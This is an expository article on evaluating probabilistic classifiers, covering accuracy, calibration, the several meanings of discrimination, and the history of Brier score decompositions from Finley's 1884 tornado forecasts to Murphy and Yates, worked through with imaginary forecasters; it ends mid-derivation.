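# Discrimination, accuracy and calibration in probabilistic classifiers, and the decomposition of the Brier score

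## What accuracy, calibration and discrimination measure

A probabilistic classifier is a model, rule or person that assigns each case a probability that some event will occur. Examples include a weather service that puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%, a program that estimates a patient's risk of relapse, and a mail filter that rates a message 99% likely to be spam. Such forecasts can be good in more than one way. They may fall on the right side of 50% most of the time, they may match the frequencies with which the events then happen, and they may lie close to 0 or 1 rather than near the middle. Meteorologists, psychologists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have all had to distinguish these properties, but they use different terms for them, and "discrimination" causes the most confusion.

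### Forecasts, outcomes and scores

The forecast p is the stated probability of the event, between 0 and 1. The outcome y is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. For a forecast of 70% on a day when it rained, p = 0.7 and y = 1. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event occurred. In a made-up year of records from *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, it rains on 105 days out of 365, so the base rate is 0.29.

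Accuracy is the share of cases that the classifier gets right once a cut-off has turned its probabilities into yes and no. The usual cut-off counts a forecast of 0.5 or more as yes. In the guide's records the forecasters said "rain" on 82 of the wet days and "no rain" on 222 of the dry ones, so they were right 304 times in 365, an accuracy of 0.83. That figure needs the base rate beside it. Somebody who said "no rain" every single day would have been right on 260 days, an accuracy of 0.71, without looking at the sky. Accuracy also ignores how far a forecast lies from the cut-off: 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. (Meteorologists often use "accuracy" more broadly, for any measure of agreement between forecasts and observations. Here it means the fraction correct.)

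Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains that roughly 60 of 100 events predicted at 0.6 should occur, and roughly 90 of 100 predicted at 0.9. One day's weather cannot show that a forecast of 0.6 was wrong, so calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, and it depends on which collection is chosen. Under Höltgen's own loose definition, forecasts are calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur. Most researchers use a stricter definition that applies the test separately to each group of equal forecasts, so that 80% of the events forecast at 0.8 must occur, and 30% of those forecast at 0.3.

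The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)² over all cases, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.2 scores 0.04 if the event does not occur and 0.64 if it does. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

The reason for squaring the error has to do with honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is q but states p. The Brier score she should expect, by her own lights, is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

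The last term does not depend on her forecast p, so her expected score is lowest when the squared term is zero, at p = q. If she believes the probability is 0.7, she expects a score of 0.21 from stating 0.7 and 0.30 from stating 1. This makes the score a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster states the probability she believes. The mean absolute error, the average of |p − y|, is not proper. The same forecaster expects an absolute error of 0.42 from stating 0.7 but only 0.30 from stating 1, so she can improve her expected score by exaggerating.

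*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) classes the misclassification rate, which is one minus accuracy, as proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster minimizes her expected misclassification rate by stating the probability she believes, but any other probability on the same side of one half gives the same expected rate.

### Five forecasters

Take 100 cases, in 50 of which the event occurs, and five imaginary forecasters who each give a probability for every case.

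| Forecaster | Forecasts, and the events that occurred | Accuracy | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.5 on all 100 cases (50 events) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Moderate | 0.8 on 50 cases (40 events); 0.2 on 50 (10 events) | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Extreme | 1 on 50 cases (40 events); 0 on 50 (10 events) | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Uninformed | 0.8 on 50 cases (25 events); 0.2 on 50 (25 events) | 0.5 | 0.34 |
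| Mixed | 1 on 25 cases (25 events); 0.6 on 25 (15 events); 0.4 on 25 (10 events); 0 on 25 (no events) | 0.8 | 0.12 |

In the group that Moderate puts at 0.8, each of the 40 events has a squared error of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of the 10 non-events has a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64, for a sum of 1.6 + 6.4 = 8. The group at 0.2 has 10 events at 0.64 each and 40 non-events at 0.04 each, which also sum to 8. Dividing the total of 16 by the 100 cases gives Moderate a Brier score of 0.16.

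Extreme divides the cases into the same two groups as Moderate and makes the same 20 mistakes. Each mistake has a squared error of 1 and each of the 80 correct answers has a squared error of 0, so the Brier score is 0.20. The order reverses on mean absolute error, which is 0.20 for Extreme and 0.32 for Moderate, because that measure favours exaggerated probabilities.

Constant's accuracy depends a little on how a forecast of exactly 0.5 is scored. If it counts as yes, Constant predicts yes 100 times and is right 50 times, for an accuracy of 0.5. Dimitriadis and colleagues count such a forecast as half wrong, which gives the same accuracy here only because half of the cases are events.

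Constant, Moderate and Mixed are calibrated because the observed frequency equals the forecast in every group of equal forecasts. Extreme is not calibrated, since events occur in 80% of the cases it forecasts at 1 and in 20% of those it forecasts at 0. Uninformed is not calibrated either, since events occur in half of the cases in each group, whatever the forecast. All five forecasters meet Höltgen's looser criterion when all the cases are taken as one set, because each forecaster's 100 probabilities add up to 50, the number of events.

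Real forecasters can come close to a tie like the one between Moderate and Extreme. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare services that forecast solar flares a day ahead, using test data from 2016 and 2017. A Korean service misclassified 27.3% of cases and had a Brier score of 0.184, while one at Trinity College Dublin misclassified 27.5% and had a Brier score of 0.193. Under the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, the Korean service received an infinite penalty. This happens when a forecaster gives probability 0 to something that then occurs, and Extreme would receive the same penalty.

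### What people mean by discrimination

In ordinary speech, discrimination is the unfair treatment of a group, and some research on classifiers uses the word that way. *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (2015) measures it as the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. If a lender's model approves 70% of the applicants from a favoured group and 50% of those from another, discrimination is 0.2. The statistical uses of the word concern forecasts and events, such as solar flares, and are unrelated to the treatment of groups.

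Most statisticians who speak of discrimination mean separation, the ability to tell apart cases that turn out differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues use "discrimination ability" for how well forecasts distinguish likelier events from less likely ones. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses "discriminability" for how well confidence estimates separate a language model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. It measures this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Uninformative confidence estimates have an AUC of 0.5. Psychologists who study forecasting tournaments also pair discrimination with calibration. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle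 and Hartman, 2018) treats both as attributes that researchers estimate by splitting the Brier score into parts.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination, for example if it always predicts the base rate. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) illustrates this with two answers that receive identical confidence, which gives an AUC of 0.5.

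Kohn's teaching notes, *Mean Bias, Mean Absolute Error, and Brier Score* (2020), describe three invented laboratories that predict whether a cancer will return within five years. AgnoSIA gives every patient the overall rate of about 20%, so its predictions are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which patients need chemotherapy. Bleakhaus sorts patients by risk but overestimates the risks by about 15 percentage points on average. Its Brier score is worse than AgnoSIA's (0.177 against 0.162), so choosing between them by Brier score alone would favor the laboratory that cannot tell its patients apart. PolyANA separates patients as well as Bleakhaus does, with smaller errors in the risks, and has the best score, 0.158. Kohn does not find comparisons of Brier scores very informative and recommends looking at calibration and separation directly.

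A model can also discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a model whose output is just under 0.5 when the event does not occur and just over 0.5 when it does. Its discrimination and accuracy are perfect, but its Brier score is about 0.25, no better than Constant's. The paper calls this model "maximally miscalibrated", which is an overstatement. Its forecasts differ from the observed frequencies by about 0.5. A model that gave 0.98 and 0.99 instead would separate the cases just as well, but if the event were rare, its forecasts would be off by nearly 1 in most cases.

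In informal writing about forecasting, "discrimination" sometimes also means how close the forecasts are to 0 or 1, regardless of the outcomes. Meteorologists call this sharpness, which is the safer term. *Forecast verification*, which follows a list of attributes by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, defines sharpness as the tendency to predict extreme values and treats it as a property of the forecasts only. It defines discrimination as forecasting an outcome more often when that outcome occurs. One can therefore compute sharpness, but not discrimination, before any outcome is known. One measure of sharpness is the mean of p(1 − p), which is 0 when every forecast is 0 or 1 and 0.25 when every forecast is 0.5.

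Some researchers measure discriminatory power with a statistic of the forecasts alone, on the condition that the forecasts are calibrated. *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* (So and Sham, 2010) includes the spread of predicted disease risks among its indices of how well a genetic test predicts. If the risks are calibrated, their variance divided by the largest variance possible with the same mean equals the mean predicted risk of people who get the disease minus that of people who do not. For example, Moderate's forecasts lie 0.3 either side of their mean of 0.5, so their variance is 0.09. The largest possible variance with that mean is 0.25, which gives a ratio of 0.36. The average forecast is 0.68 for events and 0.32 for non-events, and the difference is also 0.36.

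Uninformed gives the same two numbers equally often. The variance is still 0.09 and the ratio still 0.36, but the average forecast is 0.5 for both events and non-events, a difference of zero. The equality requires calibrated forecasts, which So and Sham have by construction because they derive the predicted risks from the same model that determines who falls ill.

In *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, Delong and Wüthrich (2026) define discrimination as the extent to which a predictor departs from a constant prediction equal to the overall mean. They discuss the Gini index, a familiar measure of income inequality, as a measure of discriminatory power. The index is the average absolute difference between two predictions drawn at random, divided by twice the mean prediction, so it can be calculated from the predictions alone. Moderate and Uninformed both have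 a Gini index of 0.3. Delong and Wüthrich therefore restrict this use of the index to calibrated predictors, and even then they advise against using it to choose between models.

This condition of calibration helps explain why "discrimination" came to mean both the spread of predictions and the separation of outcomes. The paper on *iCARE*, a software package for building and testing models of disease risk, uses both meanings within a few lines. It starts from well-calibrated models, links good discriminatory ability to a good amount of spread in the predicted risks, and then measures discrimination by the AUC. That step is natural for calibrated models, but it would be a mistake for Uninformed, whose predictions are spread out but don't separate the outcomes.

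The meaning of "discrimination" is still shifting. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, reserve the word for measures that depend on a cut-off, such as precision (the share of yes-forecasts that are correct) and recall (the share of events that were forecast), and classify the AUC as a ranking measure. Readers of a new paper therefore have to check the formula to know what was measured.

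Moderate, Extreme and Mixed each classify 80 of 100 cases correctly. No measure based on a 0.5 cut-off can distinguish them, because all three predict yes for 40 of the events and 10 of the non-events. Their Brier scores, however, are 0.16, 0.20 and 0.12. Extreme and Mixed are both sharper than Moderate, but Extreme scores worse and Mixed scores better.

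## From percentage correct to Murphy's decomposition, 1884 to 1973

In the spring of 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day he studied the weather map and declared each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes, usually for an eight-hour period. He published the results that July, and other writers argued about them for the next nine years. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) traces the first substantial discussion of how to judge forecasts to this dispute. Allan Murphy had published his own decomposition of the Brier score in 1973.

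### Finley's tornadoes

Murphy adds up Finley's results for the three months as follows, with "favourable" read as a forecast of a tornado.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 occasions out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%.

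Yet Finley's forecasts did separate occasions when a tornado was more likely from those when it was less likely. A tornado occurred on 28% of the occasions he called favourable and on only 0.9% of those he called unfavourable. The percentage correct hides this difference because tornadoes are so rare that the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, which were easy to get right, dominate the total.

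Gilbert remedied this by leaving those successes out and allowing for luck. If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions, about 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 of them would have coincided with a tornado. Gilbert subtracted this number from the 28 hits, and also from the 123 occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed. The ratio of the two results is 26.2/121.2, or 0.216.

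The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another measure in November. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, 28/51, and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado, 72/2,752, to get 0.523. Peirce reasoned that a forecaster who was infallible on 52.3% of occasions and guessed at random on the rest would, in the long run, produce the same four counts. Someone who always says "no tornado" scores zero on both Peirce's measure and Gilbert's.

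M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, scored Finley's forecasts at 0.142 on a third measure, which also removes the agreement expected by chance. In 1888 he contrasted "discriminate" measures of association, which remove chance agreement, with "indiscriminate" ones, which do not. His use of "discriminate" is close to what statisticians now mean by discrimination as separation. Doolittle thought Finley's mistake was to average the success rates of two unlike classes of prediction, 28% for "tornado" and 99.1% for "no tornado". He thought correcting this average for chance only made its worthlessness "less apparent".

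Doolittle pointed out that his measure gives the top mark of 1 to a forecaster who is wrong on every occasion, as well as to one who is always right. Peirce's measure gives the forecaster who is always wrong −1. Either mark is defensible, because someone who is always wrong about tornadoes has separated them perfectly from calm weather but given each the wrong label.

None of these measures accounted for degrees of confidence, because Finley's forecasts came in only two kinds. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, argued that forecasters should attach a number to each prediction to show how confident they were in it. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) give his results for 1,951 predictions in their review *Calibration of Probabilities*. Of the predictions he marked 5 ("almost certain"), 98.5% came true, compared with 93.8% of those he marked 4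 and 78.7% of those he marked 3 ("doubtful"). Predictions with higher marks evidently came true more often, but the marks were not probabilities, and Cooke had no single score that combined them with the outcomes.

### Brier's remedy for hedging

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau supplied such a score in 1950. He wanted to fix a problem that Gilbert's example implies. If the Signal Corps had paid Finley by the percentage correct, he would have earned most by calling every district unfavourable for tornadoes unless he thought a tornado there more likely than not, and the public would never have received his best information. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) calls this "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier observed that a forecaster may find it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect his score than to work out the weather, and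 may then forecast something other than what he expects. Brier held that a verification scheme should not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. He doubted that this was possible in general, but thought it was possible when forecasters state probabilities.

Brier's score adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes. With two outcomes, rain and no rain, each error counts twice and the score runs from 0 to 2. Halving it gives the version commonly used today, the mean of (p − y)². Brier illustrated his score with ten actual forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19 on his scale, or about 0.10 on the modern one. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have done best to say 0.3 every time, scoring 0.42 (0.21 on the modern scale). One who relied on a long-term average of 0.2 would have scored 0.44.

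Under this score, a forecaster gains nothing by feigning certainty. Brier expected that a little experience would convince anyone who forecast only probabilities of zero and one, without the skill to justify them, that "he is fooling nobody but himself". The forecaster also gains nothing by always naming the most common outcome. If he has no skill, he should state the base rate, which is more informative than Gilbert's "no tornado" because it at least tells the public how rare tornadoes are.

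The Weather Bureau tried the score for several months on forecasts of precipitation over six-hour periods. Brier attributed most of the early criticism to misunderstanding, or to forecasters' disillusionment at discovering how seldom they could forecast rain with much confidence. In a series of 85 forecasts, rain followed about half of those that gave it a probability between 0.80 and 1.00, and 7% of those that gave it less than 0.20. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. He also saw that a good match between forecasts and observed frequencies would not be enough, because it also matters how often the forecaster uses the extreme classes, where Brier thought the most useful forecasts generally fall.

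Brier went too far when he wrote that the score can improve only if both the correlation between forecast and observed probabilities and the proportion of forecasts in the extreme classes increase. If Extreme, one of the five imaginary forecasters, said 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0, the forecasts would match Moderate's and the Brier score would improve from 0.20 to 0.16, even though the forecasts had moved away from the extremes. Brier had named two influences on the score but had not separated them, so a forecaster with a poor score could not tell which had caused it.

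### Sorting and labelling

Frederick Sanders, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the forecaster's work into two tasks. The forecaster sorts the cases into groups, from least to most likely, and then labels each group with a probability. Moderate and Extreme sort the 100 cases identically and differ only in the labels. Moderate and Uninformed use the same labels, 0.8 and 0.2, but Uninformed sorts so badly that the event occurs in half the cases in each group. Sanders (1963) showed that the Brier score is the sum of a measure of labelling and a measure of sorting.

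To derive his formula, put all the cases that received the same forecast into one group. Call that forecast f_k, where k is the number of the group, and let o_k be the observed frequency, the share of the group's cases in which the event occurred. Each event in the group has a squared error of (1 − f_k)² and each non-event has a squared error of f_k². Since events make up a share o_k of the group, its mean squared error is

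o_k(1 − f_k)² + (1 − o_k)f_k².

Multiplying this out leaves f_k² − 2f_k o_k + o_k. Adding and subtracting o_k² then gives

(f_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k).

The Brier score is the average of these group results, with each group weighted by the number of cases in it. So

Brier score = mean of (f_k − o_k)² + mean of o_k(1 − o_k).

The reliability term is the mean of (f_k − o_k)². It measures how far the labels are from the frequencies in their groups, and it is zero when every label equals its group's frequency. Extreme labels 50 cases 1, and the frequency in that group is 0.8, so the squared gap is 0.04. The gap is the same size in the group labelled 0, so Extreme's reliability term is 0.04. Moderate's labels match the frequencies exactly, so its reliability term is 0.

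The mean of o_k(1 − o_k) measures sorting, and here too lower is better. The formula contains only outcomes, but the forecaster influences it because the forecasts determine which cases are grouped together, as Yates (1982) explains in *External Correspondence*, a psychologist's review of ways to split the Brier score. The value of o_k(1 − o_k) is zero if a group contains only events or only non-events, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the group is an even mixture. Moderate's groups have frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2, so both give 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and Extreme's groups give the same.

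The two parts add up to the scores: 0 + 0.16 = 0.16 for Moderate and 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 for Extreme. Uninformed has a gap of 0.3 in each group, so its reliability term is 0.09. Both of its groups are half events and half non-events, so its sorting term is 0.25 and its total is 0.34. Mixed has four labels that all match the frequencies, so its reliability term is 0. Its groups have frequencies of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which give sorting values of 0, 0.24, 0.24 and 0. The mean of these values, 0.12, is also its total.

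The formula is exact only when all the forecasts in each group are equal, so it suits forecasters who use only a few probabilities. Sanders had worked with such forecasts for years. Lichtenstein and colleagues reproduce a calibration curve from his 1958 paper, which collected 12,635 predictions of wind, temperature, cloud, visibility and other weather, all in steps of a tenth from 0 to 1. If no two forecasts were equal, every group would contain a single case, o_k would always be 0 or 1, and the sorting would look perfect whatever the forecaster's ability. Analysts deal with this by rounding forecasts into bins, which introduces some error.

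Sanders tested his ideas on many short-range forecasts by instructors and students in his institute's weather laboratory. To measure skill, he compared the Brier score of each set of forecasts with that of a control that always stated the climatological probability, the long-run frequency of the event. He expressed the difference as a percentage of the control's score. If the base rate of the 100 cases serves as the control, Moderate has a skill of (0.25 − 0.16)/0.25 = 36%, Extreme 20%, Mixed 52% and Uninformed −36%. Sanders found that even inexperienced forecasters had skill, except with events that happened very rarely or nearly always. He also found that the average judgment of two or more forecasters with similar experience was more skilful than the best individual's forecasts.

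### Murphy's three terms

Sanders's measure of sorting makes it hard to compare forecasters who face different events. If it rains on a tenth of the days in a desert, a forecaster there who gives rain a probability of 0.1 every day scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. This is better than Moderate's 0.16, even though the desert forecaster has not sorted the days at all.

The solution is to compare each group with the base rate, which takes one more step of algebra. Let b be the base rate. The observed frequencies o_k, weighted by group size, average to b, because every case belongs to exactly one group. Sanders's measure of sorting, the mean of o_k(1 − o_k), is therefore b minus the mean of o_k². The mean squared distance of the frequencies from the base rate, the mean of (o_k − b)², works out in the same way as the mean of o_k² minus b². Using one expression to replace the mean of o_k² in the other gives

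mean of o_k(1 − o_k) = b(1 − b) − mean of (o_k − b)².

Put this into Sanders's formula, and the Brier score becomes

Brier score = mean of (f_k − o_k)² − mean of (o_k − b)² + b(1 − b),

or reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, introduced this form. The "vector" in the title is the list of probabilities that a forecaster gives to all the possible outcomes, for Murphy, like Brier, allowed for more than two.

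The uncertainty term, b(1 − b), is the Brier score of a forecaster who always states the base rate. It is largest, at 0.25, when events and non-events are equally common, and it shrinks towards zero as the event becomes very rare or very common. For the desert forecaster it is 0.09, so the resolution is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0, as expected for someone who gives the same forecast every day.

The base rate is 0.5 for all five imaginary forecasters, so the uncertainty term is 0.25. Moderate's groups have frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2, both 0.3 away from the base rate, so its resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Mixed has two groups 0.5 away from the base rate and two 0.1 away, so its resolution is the average of 0.25, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.01, which is 0.13.

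| Forecaster | Reliability term | Resolution | Uncertainty term | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Moderate | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Extreme | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Uninformed | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Constant and Uninformed both have a resolution of zero, because events are equally common in all of their groups. Uninformed has a much worse Brier score, entirely because of its reliability term. Its forecasts vary from case to case but are unrelated to the outcomes, while Constant gives every case the same forecast. Moderate and Mixed are both perfectly calibrated, and Mixed scores better because it correctly assigns probabilities of 0 or 1 to 50 cases.

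Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, describes Murphy's derivation of the formula as repeatedly solving quadratic equations and using geometrical arguments, and offers a shorter derivation that also makes the terms easier to interpret. The shorter derivation compares the Brier scores of three sets of forecasts: the originals, a recalibrated set that replaces each group's forecast with the group's observed frequency, and a set that forecasts the base rate for every case. Reliability is the original score minus the recalibrated score, and resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score.

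Recalibrating Extreme's forecasts turns them into Moderate's. Extreme scores 0.20, Moderate 0.16 and the base rate 0.25. Extreme's poor labels therefore add 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04 to its score, and its sorting is worth 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. Recalibrating Uninformed's forecasts turns them into Constant's, which lowers the score by 0.09, from 0.34 to 0.25, but the resulting forecasts add nothing to the base rate.

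Separating out the uncertainty term can reverse a comparison between forecasters. Yates imagines two diagnosticians who see different patients. Diagnostician A has a Brier score of 0.13, which is better than diagnostician B's 0.23. The disease is present in 10% of A's patients and 45% of B's, so the uncertainty terms are 0.09 and 0.2475. A's score is 0.04 worse than if A had given every patient a probability of 10%, while B's is 0.0175 better than if B had given every patient a probability of 45%. Yates concludes that B is more skilled.

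Forecasters can sometimes influence the uncertainty term, however. Psychologists often ask people to choose between two answers and then state the probability, from 0.5 to 1, that they chose correctly. The "event" is then that the chosen answer is right, so its base rate is the person's own success rate. Someone who answers 70% of the questions correctly has an uncertainty term of 0.21, and someone who answers 90% correctly has one of 0.09. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest calling the uncertainty term "knowledge" in such experiments. Resolution in these experiments measures how well a person's confidence distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones, rather than how well she distinguishes true statements from false ones.

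Murphy's formula forces a trade-off between calibration and resolution only when forecasters have the same Brier score on the same cases. Of two such forecasters, the one with higher resolution must also have the larger reliability term, and so worse calibration. Merkle and Hartman, whose work on forecasting tournaments uses a weighted version of the formula, write that better calibration is related to worse discrimination and vice versa. But when Brier scores differ, one forecaster can do better on both measures. Mixed, for example, has better calibration and higher resolution than either Uninformed or Extreme.

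### Resolution without the right labels

The formula for resolution does not include the label f_k. Forecasts affect resolution only by determining which cases are grouped together, so Moderate and Extreme have the same resolution of 0.09. If Extreme replaced its forecasts of 1 and 0 with 0.51 and 0.49, or with 0.03 and 0.02, its resolution would still be 0.09.

The order of the labels does not affect resolution either. Suppose a forecaster says 0 whenever the event will occur and 1 whenever it will not. The observed frequency is then 1 among the cases with a forecast of 0, and 0 among those with a forecast of 1. With a base rate of 0.5, both frequencies are 0.5 away from it and the resolution is 0.25, the highest value possible. The reliability term is 1, also the highest possible, so the Brier score is 1 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, the worst possible score. Anybody who had seen the records could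 forecast perfectly by reversing the labels.

Yates describes a stock-market analyst who assigns an even number of tenths (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on) to every day on which the Dow Jones average will rise, and an odd number of tenths to every day on which it will not. The numbers are absurd as probabilities, but their resolution is perfect because no forecast value is given both to a day with a rise and to a day without one.

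The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international body of meteorologists, accepts this consequence in its definition of resolution, under which a forecast system can have resolution "even if the forecasts are wrong". Researchers also commonly use the AUC to measure discrimination in the sense of separation, but unlike resolution, it depends on the order of the forecasts. The forecaster who reverses 0 and 1 has an AUC of 0, because every event receives a lower forecast than every non-event. The same forecasts can therefore have a resolution of 0.25 and an AUC of 0.

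Zhu and Ebert point out that a forecaster can in principle always correct poor reliability by statistical means, but cannot improve resolution by adjusting forecasts to match the frequencies that followed them. Resolution depends on how the forecasts group the cases, and changing the probability given to a whole group does not separate the cases within it. The adjustment can even lower resolution if it gives the same probability to two groups whose observed frequencies differ. To raise resolution, the forecaster needs a better way of telling the cases apart, such as new observations or a better theory of tornadoes.

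The Brier score of Finley's forecasts can depend heavily on the probabilities assigned to his labels. If "favourable" means a probability of 1 and "unfavourable" a probability of 0, each of his 95 errors adds 1 to the sum of squared errors, and the Brier score is 95/2,803 = 0.0339. Someone who always gives a tornado a probability of 0 scores 51/2,803 = 0.0182. The Brier score then ranks Gilbert's constant forecaster above Finley by the same margin as the percentage correct did, because for forecasts of 0 and 1 it equals the share of errors.

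Murphy's formula breaks Finley's score of 0.0339 into a reliability term of 0.0186 plus an uncertainty term of 0.0179, minus a resolution term of 0.0025. The reliability term is more than half of the sum before resolution is subtracted, and it comes mainly from treating "favourable" as a certainty when a tornado followed only 28% of the time. If the two forecasts had been given the observed frequencies, 0.28 and 0.0085, as probabilities, the same sorting would have scored 0.0153, which is better than the constant forecaster's 0.0182. Finley could not have known those frequencies in advance, so 0.0153 slightly overstates how well he could have done. But the verification treated a tornado as certain in a favourable district, which he never claimed.

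The resolution of 0.0025 is small because tornadoes are rare, and no forecaster could have exceeded 0.0179 on these occasions. Finley reached 14.2% of that maximum. This matches the 0.142 that Doolittle gave him in 1885, because Doolittle's measure equals resolution divided by the uncertainty term for any forecaster who uses only two labels. Like Murphy's resolution, Doolittle's measure depends only on how the forecaster sorts the occasions, so a forecaster who is wrong every time gets full marks.

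### Rival names for the terms

The word "resolution" has two meanings in this literature. Yates reports that Sanders used it for the mean of o_k(1 − o_k), which a good forecaster makes as small as possible. Murphy used it for the mean of (o_k − b)², which a good forecaster makes as large as possible. Yates therefore calls them "Sanders resolution" and "Murphy resolution". For Moderate, the Sanders resolution is 0.16 and the Murphy resolution is 0.09. For Mixed, they are 0.12 and 0.13.

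On any one set of cases, Sanders resolution and Murphy resolution add up to the uncertainty term, so a forecaster who improves one improves the other by the same amount. Yates says both reflect the same skill, the ability to discriminate between occasions when the event will occur and occasions when it will not. The two measures can disagree when the base rate changes. The desert forecaster, for example, has a better Sanders resolution than Moderate but a Murphy resolution of zero. Accordingly, in his 1973 abstract, Murphy describes his reliability term, but not his new measure of resolution, as equivalent to the one in his earlier partition.

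In 1963 Sanders had used "validity" for labelling and "sharpness" for sorting, terms he took from earlier writers, including the statistician Irwin Bross. His measure of sorting depends on the outcomes, unlike sharpness as meteorologists now usually define it. Moderate and Uninformed use the same labels equally often, so they are equally sharp in this modern sense, but they score 0.16 and 0.25 on Sanders's measure.

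The term "refinement" comes from the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg, whose *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983) begins by comparing calibrated forecasters without using a score. One forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone who saw only the first one's forecasts could turn them into a calibrated set with the other's pattern of probabilities, using a random device if necessary. Mixed is more refined than Moderate, because replacing every 1 and 0.6 in Mixed's forecasts with 0.8, and every 0.4 and 0 with 0.2, gives a calibrated set with the same pattern as Moderate's. The reverse is impossible, because Moderate's forecasts do not identify 25 cases in which the event is certain. The forecaster who always states the base rate is the least refined.

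Some pairs of forecasters cannot be ranked in this way. One such pair is Moderate and a new calibrated forecaster who says 1 on 10 cases, 0 on 10 others and 0.5 on the remaining 80. Moderate's forecasts do not identify the certain cases, and the new forecaster's do not contain enough information to divide all 100 cases into groups at 0.8 and 0.2, so neither forecaster is more refined than the other. To rank every pair, DeGroot and Fienberg use proper scoring rules, and they show that a forecaster's overall score splits into a part for calibration and a part for refinement. With the Brier score, the refinement part is again the mean of o_k(1 − o_k), apart from a change of sign, because they count higher scores as better. The mean is 0.16 for Moderate and 0.20 for the new forecaster, so Moderate scores better.

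The refinement term is therefore the same number as Sanders resolution, and it is smaller for a more refined forecaster. The table lists the main names, where b is again the base rate.

| Quantity | Names | Best value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of (f_k − o_k)² | Reliability (Sanders, Murphy); reliability-in-the-small (Yates); miscalibration (Merkle and Hartman) | 0 |
| Mean of o_k(1 − o_k) | Sanders resolution (Yates); refinement term | 0 |
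| Mean of (o_k − b)² | Resolution (Murphy); Murphy resolution (Yates); discrimination (Merkle and Hartman) | b(1 − b) |
| b(1 − b) | Uncertainty (Murphy); variance of the outcome index (Yates) | Set by the events |

"Reliability" can also be misleading, because a forecaster with high reliability in the ordinary sense has a low reliability term. Merkle and Hartman prefer "miscalibration" for this reason. Earlier psychologists had used several names for calibration itself. Lichtenstein and colleagues list "realism", "appropriateness of confidence", "external validity" and "secondary validity" alongside Murphy's "reliability".

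## Discrimination as the separation of outcomes in psychology and medicine, from 1982

Murphy's resolution has two drawbacks as a measure of how well a forecaster separates events from non-events. It requires grouping equal forecasts, and it gives the highest possible score to a forecaster who separates the cases perfectly but reverses the labels. In 1982 the psychologist J. Frank Yates decomposed the Brier score in a way that avoids both problems. Medical researchers mostly use a third measure, the AUC, which depends only on the order of the forecasts. All three measures are called discrimination, and they can rank the same forecasters differently.

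### The covariance decomposition

Write p̄ for the mean forecast and b for the base rate. Any single error can be broken up as

p − y = (p − p̄) − (y − b) + (p̄ − b).

Square this and average over all the cases. The products that involve the constant p̄ − b vanish, because deviations from a mean average to zero, and the result is

Brier score = b(1 − b) + variance of forecasts + (p̄ − b)² − 2 × covariance.

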